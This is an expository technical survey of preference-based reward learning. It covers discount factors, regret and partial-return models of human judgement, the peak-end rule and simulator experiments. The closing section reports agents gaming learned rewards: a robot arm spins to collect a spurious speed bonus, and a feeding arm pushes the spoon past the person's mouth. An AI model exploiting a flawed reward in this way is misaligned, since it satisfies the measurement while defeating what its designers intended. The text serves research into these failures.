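Finally, the bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. For a modest network with 100,000 16-bit weights, this logarithm is about 1.1 million, before accounting for the horizon, the coverage or the precision required. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task. The theorems give no guarantee with so few, so the method's success must come from how networks generalise and which clips people saw.

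## Why comparisons say little about timing

Even perfect step rewards don't determine what an agent should do, because that also depends on how much delay matters. Reinforcement learning represents the effect of delay with the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99, 10 points that arrive after 49 steps count as 10 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 6.1.

The standard reward model adds up the step rewards in a clip without discounting them, so it ignores any information that a person's comparisons might carry about delay. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that this treats the person as indifferent to when things happen within the clip. They add that it would also have been reasonable to use explicit discounting or to infer the person's own discount function.

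### Reordering a clip changes nothing

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Suppose the robot in the corridor grazes somebody at step 10 and reaches the star at step 30. The rewards add up to −2 + 5 = 3. If the two events swap places, the total is still 3, so the reward model predicts that a person comparing the two clips is equally likely to choose either one.

The instructions Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors also didn't depend on the order of steps. In one task, a robot arm had to keep its tip close to a red dot. Contractors were told to prefer an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance to one that was near for a while and far for a while. A sum of step rewards can express that rule if the penalty grows faster than the distance. If the penalty is the squared distance, steps at distances 0 and 2 give a total penalty of 4 in either order, while two steps at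 distance 1 give a total of 2.

If the person does care about timing, the learner has to attribute the preference to something else. In clip E, the robot drives for 5 steps, reaches the star and waits for the remaining 35. In clip F, it takes a detour, drives for 35 steps, reaches the star and waits for 5. The person prefers E because the robot arrived sooner. Both clips contain one star, so its reward cancels. E has 30 more steps of waiting and F has 30 more steps of driving, so the update raises the reward for waiting and lowers the reward for driving. A robot trained on this comparison alone would never set off. A reward model that also uses the robot's position could avoid this by rewarding only waiting beside the star, but it would still be rewarding waiting instead of speed.

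### Two stages with different objectives

After fitting rewards without a discount, engineers usually train the policy with one. Christiano and colleagues used discount factors of 0.995 for the simulated robots and 0.99 for the Atari games.

Reinforcement learning discounts future rewards mostly for computational reasons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that economists treat the discount factor as a fact about a person, their willingness to trade the present for the future. In reinforcement learning it also keeps infinite sums finite and makes the standard algorithms converge, so engineers often choose it as a tuning parameter. In a grid delivery task from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on a badly learned reward may never end the task, which gives a total reward of minus infinity without discounting.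 With γ = 0.999 and a reward of −1 per step, the total is −1,000.

The two stages can therefore rank the same behaviour differently. Suppose one 50-step clip earns 10 points at its first step, and another earns 12 at its last, 49 steps later. The reward model scores the clips 10 and 12, and predicts that a person will pick the second 88% of the time. Policy training with γ = 0.99 discounts the 12 points to 12 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 7.3, and so favours the first clip. The ranking reverses for any discount factor below about 0.9963. The later reward is worth 9.4 at 0.995 and 11.4 at 0.999.

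In the clips that Christiano and colleagues used, the gap was smaller. The last step of a 25-step Atari clip keeps 79% of its weight at γ = 0.99, and the last step of a 60-step robot clip keeps 74% at γ = 0.995. But the policy plays for much longer than a clip. In the Atari games, a reward 69 steps away, or less than five seconds of play, counted half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counted about a ten-thousandth as much. The people who compared the 1.7-second clips had not asked for later rewards to be discounted this way.

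The agent takes the 10 points because its planning is short-sighted, even though the rewards are right. An engineer who sees this could easily mistake it for an error in the reward model.

If the person does discount, the delay can be counted twice, once in the learned reward and again by the policy. Suppose an early event is worth 10 to them and a late event 12, they discount at 0.99 per step, and the late event always comes 49 steps into a clip. An undiscounted reward model also trained on clips with neither event will learn values of 10 and 7.3. The policy then discounts the 7.3 again, to about 4.5. If the agent later finds a way to get the late event immediately, it will still choose the early one, although the person would now prefer the late one.

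### One-step segments carry no information about the discount

The proof by Knox and colleagues that one-step comparisons can't reveal the discount factor is short. With discounting, the partial return of a segment of n steps is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁.

When n = 1, the partial return is just r₀, so every value of γ gives the same predicted preferences and the same loss on any dataset. But the best policy often depends on γ, and in those cases even unlimited one-step comparisons can't determine it. They could establish that one event is worth 2 points more than another, but not whether the better event is worth waiting 49 steps for. Under partial return, the only solution is to supply the discount factor along with the data. Knox and colleagues point out that earlier work on identifiability had assumed it was known.

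A judge who compares regret does reveal something about γ, even from a single step. Taking the 10 points has a Q\* of 10, and starting to wait has a Q\* of 12γ⁴⁹. If γ is 0.99, waiting is a mistake that loses 2.7 points, and if γ is 1, taking the 10 points is a mistake that loses 2. Regret depends on γ because it includes a forecast of future reward, which the judge has to make.

The proof applies to language models because developers commonly treat a whole response as one step. Knox and colleagues list the most prominent systems up to 2022 as examples. If the task ends with the response, there is no later reward to discount and the gap does no harm. It matters when a developer uses the same reward model to train for longer conversations. Suppose the reward model gives 0.8 to a quick answer that ends the conversation, 0.2 to a clarifying question and 1.0 to the better answer that follows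 it. With a discount factor of γ, asking first is worth 0.2 + γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. The comparisons that produced these scores were between single responses, so they can't be used to determine whether γ is that high.

A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), therefore calls it arbitrary to set γ above 0 after learning from such data with the partial-return model. It suggests the regret model as a more consistent alternative, but notes that this model requires estimating optimal behavior for each candidate reward function, which is hard in tasks as complex as those of language models.

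### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

A single factor γ implies *exponential* discounting, in which a reward after t steps has weight γᵗ. Each further step of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, whether it comes tomorrow or in a year. Psychologists and economists have found that people don't usually discount this way. A popular alternative is *hyperbolic* discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, which falls steeply at first and then flattens.

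Under hyperbolic discounting, a person can change their mind just because time passes. Suppose they choose between $1 on one day and $1.10 the next, with k = 0.2 per day. If the first day is today, the $1 is worth 1 and the $1.10 is worth 1.10/1.2, or about 0.92, so they take the $1. If the first day is a year away, the values are about 0.0135 and 0.0148, so they prefer to wait for the $1.10. When the year is up, they will prefer the $1. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), which uses a similar example, points out that exponential discounting can't produce such *preference reversals*.

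*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the later benefits have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the outset, because its value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 for going home.

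What such a person does depends on how they handle the conflict. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and never buys it. All three behave identically under exponential discounting, and Skalse and Abate cite earlier proofs that no other kind of discounting is consistent over time. So an engineer who wants to train an agent on hyperbolic preferences must also decide which of the three it should be. A resolute agent may need a policy that depends on the time as well as the state, while the other two never need one, at least in tasks that are sure to end within a fixed number of steps.

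Computing hyperbolic discounting is less of an obstacle. A hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of exponential curves, so a program can learn values for several discount factors and combine them. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) built an agent this way in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. Learning values over several horizons at once often improved on a strong standard agent, even without hyperbolic discounting.

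### What watching behaviour reveals

Skalse and Abate also prove that a person's behaviour doesn't determine their rewards precisely enough to work out the right policy under a different discount function, even if the learner knows exactly how the person discounts. Their theorems concern *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers rewards from behaviour, so they don't show that comparisons fail in the same way.

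Suppose an agent decides at the start of a task whether to enter a room, where it then takes one more action. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward one step away has half its weight. A second reward function adds 1 point for entering and subtracts 2 from every action inside. When the agent decides whether to enter, the change is worth 1 − 2/2 = 0, and inside the room all the options get worse by the same amount. The agent therefore behaves exactly as before, and an observer can't tell the two reward functions apart. But an engineer who plans with the second reward function and γ = 0.99 will value entering the room 0.98 points lower. If the changes are 100 and 200 points instead, the difference is 98 points, which is enough to overturn most decisions.

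Skalse and Abate show that, even with unlimited observation, this happens in nearly every environment where tasks end within a fixed number of steps if the person and the planner give different relative weights to a reward one step away. Two exponential discounters with different values of γ meet this condition.

One-step comparisons have the opposite weakness. They show how rewards differ but not how the person discounts them, whereas behaviour reflects both without separating the two. Such comparisons would show that the rewards in the room had been altered, because entering it would score 1 more and acting inside it would score 2 less.

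### No discount, a fixed one or an inferred one

In an appendix on discounting, Knox and colleagues suspect that learning works best if the reward model and the policy both use the same discounting the rater used while judging. But they give reasons to doubt that an engineer can arrange this. Nobody can observe a rater's discount factor, and most people don't discount exponentially unless they have learned to, as in some financial jobs. They are therefore sceptical of fixing the discount factor below 1. They consider hyperbolic discounting a strong candidate for interpreting preferences over segments, but they warn that the topic lacked a rigorous treatment and call their own guidance speculative.

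In Rawat's simulation of a job search, the scripted labeller, the reward model and the planner all used a discount factor of 0.95. With 5,000 comparisons of 15-period careers, a neural reward model led to a policy worth 99.9% of the best possible. Rawat didn't test a mismatched factor, so the simulation doesn't show how much the match contributed. One-step segments did badly, although the learner knew the discount factor. Rawat argues that single steps carry little information about long-run value. A simpler reason may be that every segment began with the worker unemployed and on the same benefit, which would leave nothing to compare in a single step.

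Inferring the discount from comparisons requires long clips in which the same event happens at different times. Suppose a star is worth 5 points and a person cares 1% less about it for every minute of delay. If one Atari-length clip has the star at the start and another has it at the end, the person will prefer the earlier star about 50.03% of the time. It would take roughly two million comparisons for the difference from 50% to equal its standard error. Longer segments would increase that difference but leave more candidate steps in each comparison. This tradeoff may be acceptable. When Knox and colleagues varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps in 30 simulated grid worlds, with scripted labellers and no discounting, longer segments helped the partial-return learner, even though they had expected credit assignment to get harder.

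It is also unclear whether raters discount at all when they judge a clip. Studies of discounting mostly ask people to choose between rewards that they will receive themselves, whereas a rater watches what a robot has already done and isn't waiting for a reward. Raters may even give the end of a clip extra weight, as the peak-end rule in psychology would suggest, and a discount factor below 1 would then wrongly give it less. The same uncertainty remains if a language model replaces the raters. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered GPT-4o choices between $1,000 now and other sums months later, and a hyperbolic curve fitted its answers better than an exponential one, but the experiment didn't test how the model judges clips.

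For clips of a second or two, it seems best to leave the discount out of the reward model. Any impatience the raters feel would be too small to measure at that length, and a made-up discount factor would add error. The policy's discount factor should be as close to 1 as training allows, and the engineer should treat it as a computational compromise, not as something the raters wanted. Knox and colleagues expect that deep reinforcement learning will eventually not need artificially low values. For trajectories that last hours, people may care a good deal about delay, and asking them about it directly will probably take less effort than inferring it from their choices.

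### A discount does not locate the bad step

With discounting, the loss no longer pushes equally on every step. In the preferred clip, the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward at step t becomes −(1 − p)γᵗ, so later steps get a weaker push. But the size of the push depends only on the step's position, and the push still raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip. In the corridor, suppose the close pass comes at step 10 and the star at step 20. With γ = 0.99, the close pass gets a weight of 0.90 and the star 0.82, so the flaw gets more credit than the achievement because it came first. Some methods discount backwards from a moment that a person has marked, but they get the timing from the mark.

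Discounting can help separate the two events only if their timing varies and the person really discounts as the learner assumes. Suppose the close pass comes at the start of some clips, with the star still at step 20. A person with γ = 0.99 would then pick such a clip over an empty one about 89% of the time, compared with 91% when the close pass comes at step 10. With enough data, the learner could infer from that small difference that the close pass is worth −2.

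If the person doesn't discount, they pick each kind of clip 95% of the time, so moving the close pass makes no difference. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 can fit these choices only with a reward of about 3.7 for the star and zero for the close pass.

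## How people judge a stretch of behaviour

The standard reward model, with or without a discount, assumes that a person scores each step of a clip and adds up the scores. Most of the relevant experiments count against this assumption. People also consider where a clip leads, and psychologists have found that a few moments can dominate a person's memory of an episode.

### The delivery task

Knox and colleagues proved theorems about their regret model and also tested it on people. In their task, a delivery van moves one square at a time on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either event ends the run. A move costs 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares hold a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. They wanted bad driving to be easy to spot and the best route to be hard to work out from most squares. The difficulty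 of finding the best route put the regret model at a disadvantage, because it assumes that people recognise the best decisions.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, learned the rules before judging any paths. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars and described the goal as maximising the van's financial outcome. The workers then drove the van on practice maps and twice on the real one. Afterwards, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of paths, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers left out the "can't tell" answers and removed anyone who did poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

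Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and the regret of every path. For each model they fitted only the overall scale of the rewards, then measured the cross-entropy loss on comparisons held back from the fitting:

| Prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicts people's choices better, but neither model predicts them well. A model that assigned a probability of about 54% to each answer people gave would have a loss of 0.62, and one that assigned about 57% would have a loss of 0.57. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because the loss on an answer of "same" is at least 0.69 under either model.

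In a task without chance, regret differs from partial return only through the values of the states where a path starts and ends. Knox and colleagues separately tested whether these values affect people's preferences, using pairs of paths whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount. People tended to favour the path that raised the value of the van's state more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 for both of the partial-return differences that had enough data to test, and chance would produce a correlation that strong less than once in 10,000 times.

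Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the human answers and computed the best policy for each. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model's policies usually still scored slightly higher. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the partial-return model. Without those comparisons, the partial-return model produced policies worse than random driving.

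### What one grid can establish

The prediction losses are better evidence than the policy results of how well each model describes people, because the policy results also reflect the constant-shift problem. Runs on the grid can end early, so this problem would hurt the partial-return learner even if people did add up rewards.

These results come from one small task in which the researchers taught people the rewards, whereas someone watching a robot usually has to decide what matters as well as how much of it there was. The instructions may also have favoured regret, since a worker who wants to maximise the van's earnings has a reason to think about the rest of the run. In contrast, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the events they saw.

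The grid also cannot separate two ways of judging that matter for credit assignment. One person might look for mistakes, while another might compare the van's prospects before and after the path and count the points won or lost on the way. Both would give the same answers, because when every move has a certain result, a path's regret equals the drop in expected total reward from its start to its end. Their answers would differ over a gamble that happened to pay off, but the task had no gambles.

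### When a reward model learns advantages

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens if people judge by regret but an engineer trains the usual reward model on their answers. Training assigns each step a number so that the sums over clips explain people's choices. People who judge by regret compare sums of optimal advantages, so training finds those advantages. The engineer calls them rewards, but they measure how much worse each action was than the best one available.

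In the earlier example, the true reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, whichever way it goes. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it, because a step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it. A reward model trained on a regret judge's answers would learn 0 and −2 as the rewards for these steps.

If the model learns the advantages exactly, mistaking them for step rewards does no harm, because the best policies stay the same. The best total an agent can collect from any state is 0, which it gets by always picking an action with an advantage of 0. The discount factor makes no difference, because a best future total of 0 is still 0 after discounting.

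The mistake can even speed up training. An agent trained on the true reward has to learn that a step away from the goal will reduce its later reward, while an agent trained on the advantages loses 2 points immediately. Across 100 small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on scores learned from 100,000 simulated regret judgements than when trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest this may explain why the partial-return model works so well in practice even though it describes people badly.

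When a person comparing two trajectories traces a later loss back to the decision that caused it, they have already done much of the credit assignment. The reward model only has to find which features go with bad decisions. But it still gets only one answer per pair, which doesn't show which of twenty moves was the mistake.

Advantages also depend on the available alternatives. If the only way to the star in the corridor leads past people, the close pass is part of the best plan, so its advantage is 0, even though the person would rather the robot kept its distance. If a clear route then opens, the close pass becomes a mistake that loses 2 points, but its learned score is still 0. The true reward of −2 would still be correct after this change.

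### Loops that never end

Real reward models learn advantages only approximately, and a constant added to every step can then ruin the result. With 1.5 added to the scores in the example, a step towards the goal gains 1.5 points and a step away loses 0.5. The agent can gain 1 point per round trip by going back and forth, so it never finishes. An agent that took the highest-scoring action in each state would still walk straight to the goal, because the constant doesn't change which action scores highest.

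The researchers predicted that the outcome would depend on whether the best such loop has a positive or negative total score. If the total is positive, an agent that treats the scores as rewards will avoid ending the task. If every loop's total is negative, the agent will seek an ending, even in a task where it should keep going. In 1,080 training runs on 90 grid worlds, they compared this agent with one that takes the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. Simulated regret judges supplied all the comparisons, so the experiment tests the consequences of the mistake but not whether people judge this way.

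A partial remedy is to let clips continue after the task ends, with the reward fixed at 0 for every step in the finished state. A clip that reaches the goal early then contains fewer ordinary steps than one that doesn't, so a constant added to every ordinary step no longer cancels out. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. The engineer could instead subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there. This works if people judge by regret, but it may change the best policy if they add up rewards, so the researchers advise against it. They also warn against relying on the partial-return model just because the mistake is often harmless, since a bias towards or against ending the task often remains.

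The same reading applies to language models whose developers treat a whole reply as one step. In the earlier example, a quick answer is worth 0.8, while a clarifying question is worth 0.2 but leads to an answer worth 1.0. A rater who counts only the reward in the visible reply prefers the quick answer. A rater who judges by regret sees that asking first leads to a total of 1.2, so the question has an advantage of 0 and the quick answer has one of −0.4. Choosing the reply with the highest score is then right for the whole conversation, with no need to pick a discount factor, but only if the rater can foresee the better answer.

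### Judgements that rest on a forecast

A judge who looks ahead may be wrong about what comes next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows a single step to the left, away from the treasure, and the other shows two steps towards it. A judge who adds up rewards prefers the single step because it incurs a smaller total penalty. Most people would prefer the clip that makes progress. But a person who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may sensibly choose the step to the left.

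This causes trouble for a learner that assumes people judge by regret. If the learner's model of the grid correctly has no wraparound, and the learner assumes the judge shares that model, it can explain the choice only by placing a large reward at the left edge. The robot then learns a goal the judge doesn't have, because the judge was wrong about the grid.

Marklund and Van Roy propose that people compare the *bootstrapped return*, which is the sum of the step rewards plus the judge's own estimate V of what will follow the last state:

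r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ).

The learner fits the reward r and the value V together, and it can tell them apart because V counts only for the state where a clip stops. For example, a chess player may care only about winning and believe that capturing the queen usually leads to a win. If a clip ends just after the capture, its last state has a high V. If the clip continues until the capturing side loses, the player has seen the outcome, and the capture adds nothing to their judgement of the clip. With enough clips of both kinds, the learner can infer that the player values the capture only because it helps to win.

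A partial-return learner can account for the judge's forecast only through the step rewards. Suppose one action is worth 0 and happens to lead to a state that the judge values at 1, while a better action is worth 0.5 and leads to a state valued at −1. The clip with the worse action scores 1 and the other scores −0.5, so the judge prefers the worse action about 82% of the time. If that pair appears often enough in the data, the learner will rank the worse action above the better one, even if the judge's forecasts are correct.

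The main theorem gives conditions under which unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the judge's goals, whatever the judge believes. The judge must want futures with more total reward, and must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second. They must also imagine that the clip has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these conditions, any pair of r and V that explains all the choices contains the right r, up to a constant. The theorem concerns trajectories that never end, where a constant is harmless.

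### The cost of separating goals from beliefs

In a simulation, two scripted judges wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but one wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the goal is worth 1 and every other square 0. At the rate of the delivery study, collecting that many comparisons would take about 400 people. When the researchers scaled up one judge's forecasts, learning became much slower, because the differences in V were much larger than the differences in reward.

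They found an easier way to remove the forecast, which is to compare clips that end in the same state. V is then the same for both and cancels, and learning speeds up. In deterministic tasks, if the clips also start in the same state, partial return, regret and bootstrapped return predict the same preference, so the engineer doesn't need to know which of the three people use. In the corridor, both runs would start at the door and stop beside the star. Such pairs are rare in clips cut at random, so an engineer would have to collect them on purpose. The learner would also still have to infer which step between the door and the star made the difference.

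If such pairs aren't available, the bootstrapped model looks like the safest assumption. Marklund and Van Roy show that, with unlimited data, it recovers a suitable reward whenever either of the other two models does. If people add up rewards, for example, the learner can set V to 0 everywhere. If they judge by regret with false beliefs, all three models fail. The paper contains no human data, so it doesn't settle how people judge.

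### Changing the judge instead of the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports three experiments that tried to make people judge paths in the way an algorithm assumes. The researchers again used a delivery grid and taught everyone the rewards. The first experiment displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities and let them practise with feedback. The third changed only the question, from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

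| Change | Intended basis of judgement | People (changed / control) | Shift in judgements | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | partial return | 39 / 42 | clear | better |
| Number displayed | regret | 43 / 42 | clear | better |
| Training, same task | partial return | 10 / 10 | clear | worse |
| Training, same task | regret | 10 / 10 | clear | better |
| Training, then a new task | partial return | 10 / 10 | clear | better |
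| Training, then a new task | regret | 10 / 10 | none | better |
| Question | partial return | 9 / 9 | small | better |
| Question | regret | 9 / 9 | small, not significant | better |

Displaying the number works only when the engineer already knows the reward function, so the researchers treat it as a proof of concept. Training is more practical but seems to be tiring. People who learned to calculate regret on the delivery grid, and then had to learn a new spaceship game, reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. Their judgements were no closer to regret than the control group's.

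The untrained control group already judged by something fairly close to regret. In the spaceship game, regret predicted their answers better than partial return predicted the answers of people trained to use partial return. This agrees with the original delivery study and suggests that judging by regret comes fairly naturally to people as long as they don't have to calculate it.

In one row of the table, people trained to add up rewards did so more faithfully than the control group, yet the partial-return learner produced worse policies from their answers. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return. More accurate answers may not help the learner when the question is uninformative.

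Another experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly. Each condition had 10 people. Asking about "better decision-making" produced no significant shift towards regret. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it significantly shifted people towards judging decisions. Small changes in wording can evidently affect people's judgements, and researchers can't yet predict how.

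The samples are also small. In most conditions, only nine or ten people supplied all the answers, but the significance tests treat every comparison as a separate observation. A couple of unusual people could therefore produce much of a small effect. The researchers judged the learned policies by reading performance curves, without a significance test.

The question people are asked affects which step they blame. They should mark down the clip in which a careful robot was unlucky if asked about outcomes, but the clip in which a careless robot was lucky if asked about decisions. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of answer because they provide different information. With a lottery, for example, judgments of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, while judgments of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

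### The worst moment and the last one

Research on memory gives reasons to doubt that the judge takes in the whole clip evenly, as all the models so far assume. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, contrast two ways of judging a past episode. A person could add up how it felt from moment to moment, or average a few remembered "snapshots" and give the other moments no weight.

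In the first experiment, 32 students watched plotless film clips, such as penguins diving or an amputation, and moved a slider to show how they felt each second. Afterwards they rated each clip as a whole. Every clip had a short version and one about three times as long. For the pleasant clips, the average rating was 50 out of 100 for the short versions and 53 for the long ones. If people rated clips by adding up how they felt each second, the gap should have been large. In a second experiment, 96 people ranked the clips. Length had little effect on the rankings, and even less when people ranked the clips from memory.

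The *peak-end rule*, a simple version of the snapshot account, predicts the overall judgement of an episode from the average of its most intense moment and its last. Fredrickson and Kahneman illustrate it with an earlier study, in which people read a series of discomfort ratings from someone else's unpleasant experience, such as exposure to loud drilling. They judged the series 2–5–8–4 to be less unpleasant than 2–5–8, although the extra rating raises the total discomfort from 15 to 19. The rule predicts this because the extra rating lowers the average of peak and end from 8 to 6. The rule accounted for 94% of the variation in these judgements, and the length of the episode added only 3%. Of all the experiments on the rule, this one is the most similar to a rater's task, because raters also judge an episode that happened to someone else.

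The rule can also affect what people choose. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 men held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 who had felt a clear improvement at the end. The other 11 split almost evenly, as the rule predicts when the end is as bad as the rest.

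Most of the men knew which trial had lasted longer, so they hadn't forgotten the extra pain. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people can recall an episode's length but often ignore it when judging the episode. They suggest that the mind represents long experiences by their transitions and singular moments, much as vision picks out the edges of objects. They allow that the rule may not always hold. For example, the direction of a trend also matters, and they suspect that the opening moments sometimes dominate.

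### From cold water to robot clips

Duration neglect alone would do little damage to a reward model, because most comparisons use clips of equal length, for which an average and a sum give the same ranking. The damage would come from weighting some moments more than others. Suppose a viewer's unease at four moments of a clip is 5, 5, 5, 5, because the robot follows someone too closely throughout. In another clip it is 1, 1, 1, 7, because the robot keeps its distance and then brushes against someone at the end. The totals are 20 and 10, but the averages of the peak and the end are 5 and 7. A viewer who judges by the peak and the end prefers the first clip, and the reward model then raises the reward for following people closely.

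If the robot brushes against the person at the start instead, the second clip becomes 7, 1, 1, 1. Its peak-end average is 4, so the judge now prefers it to the first clip. Both versions of the second clip have the same sum, so a reward model would have to weight the steps unequally to fit both preferences.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, raise this concern about comparisons of agents' behaviour. Hoping to partly reduce the effect, they showed people short videos side by side, on a loop and with no time limit. They didn't test whether the effect was present or whether looping helped. They also worry that people react to things that nearly happened, such as a crash the agent only just avoided. They think the assumption that people add up steps is popular more because it is mathematically convenient than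 because psychological evidence supports it.

People could favour clips that end well because they remember the end best or because they care about what will happen next. A direct test would have to separate these two explanations. An experimenter could add a final moment that is pleasant to watch but has no bearing on the rest of the run, and see whether people's choices change.

Until somebody does this, the size of the effect is a guess. The films lasted from about half a minute to two minutes, and the cold-water trials lasted 60 or 90 seconds. Judging a looping clip of a second and a half takes little memory. A robot rolling down a corridor also stirs less feeling than an amputation, and the rule may be weaker for mild experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, a study that reviews the rule's limits, cites surveys in which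 people's ratings of a whole day followed the duration-weighted average of its moments and depended little on how the day ended. The rule seems most likely to matter when people watch a trajectory of several minutes once and then give a single verdict, and these comparisons also leave the learner with the most steps to choose between.

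## Simulator experiments on what goes wrong in learned rewards

Researchers can't observe the reward a person attaches to a single step, so experiments with people can't check a learned reward step by step. For such a check, they usually use a simulator with a *scripted labeller*, a program that compares trajectories using a reward function the researchers chose. The learner receives the answers but not the reward function. The researchers can then compare the learned reward with the true one at every step, and train one agent on each to see whether the difference matters.

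A scripted labeler can't show how people judge. If it adds up step rewards, it compares clips exactly as the Bradley–Terry learner assumes. It doesn't give extra weight to the worst moment of a clip, make wrong forecasts or respond to the wording of the question, and it makes only the mistakes programmed into it. It also doesn't tire. One experiment below uses 52,326 comparisons for a single task, which would take a person 44 to 73 hours at the three to five seconds per pair that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed.

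A failure with a scripted labeller is more informative than a success, because a learner that goes wrong even when the labeller fits its assumptions will probably go wrong with people too. The one possible exception is a script that only adds up rewards, which may make credit assignment harder than it would be with people who judge by regret.

The experiments point to three faults. A learned reward can depend on the wrong features, barely vary from step to step, or be accurate over whole segments but unreliable for the single steps on which the agent trains.

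### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests for causal confusion in three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward, then produced worse trajectories by replacing some or all of its actions with random ones. A script compared every possible pair, so sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons.

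The largest set contains less information than its size suggests. Error-free comparisons of 324 trajectories reveal only how the trajectories rank from best to worst, which amounts to about 2,200 bits. Still, the reward models trained on them were good at predicting comparisons between trajectories they had never seen:

| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
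|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The accuracy on unseen comparisons rules out simple overfitting. Poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain the failure either, because the agents did find behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward. In Reacher, the failing agent scored 45 points under the learned reward, while the agent trained on the true reward scored only 3.4.

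The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. In the training data, fast movement correlated with slightly higher true reward, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The agent earned that bonus by spinning faster than any recorded trajectory. The Feeding agent moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where a smaller signed distance (spoon position minus mouth position) means a closer spoon. So the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

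More comparisons helped mainly in Feeding, where success rose from 6% to 44% and then to 60% as the dataset grew. Success rose from 4% to 10% in Reacher and stayed near zero in Itch Scratching.

Tien and colleagues then varied the information that the reward model received. The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied at the joints, but the model also received *distractor features*, such as joint angles and speeds. Performance improved almost linearly as they removed these features. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the misleading feature was the distance to the mouth, which the model needed.

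Leaving out a relevant feature did more damage. One learned reward led to successful feeding 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included information about the food, but only 4% when they did not. Without that information, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed the reward model and not the policy. In Itch Scratching, the model's inputs included all the measurements needed to determine whether a scratch had occurred, but it learned the task much better when the researchers added a feature that recorded each scratch.

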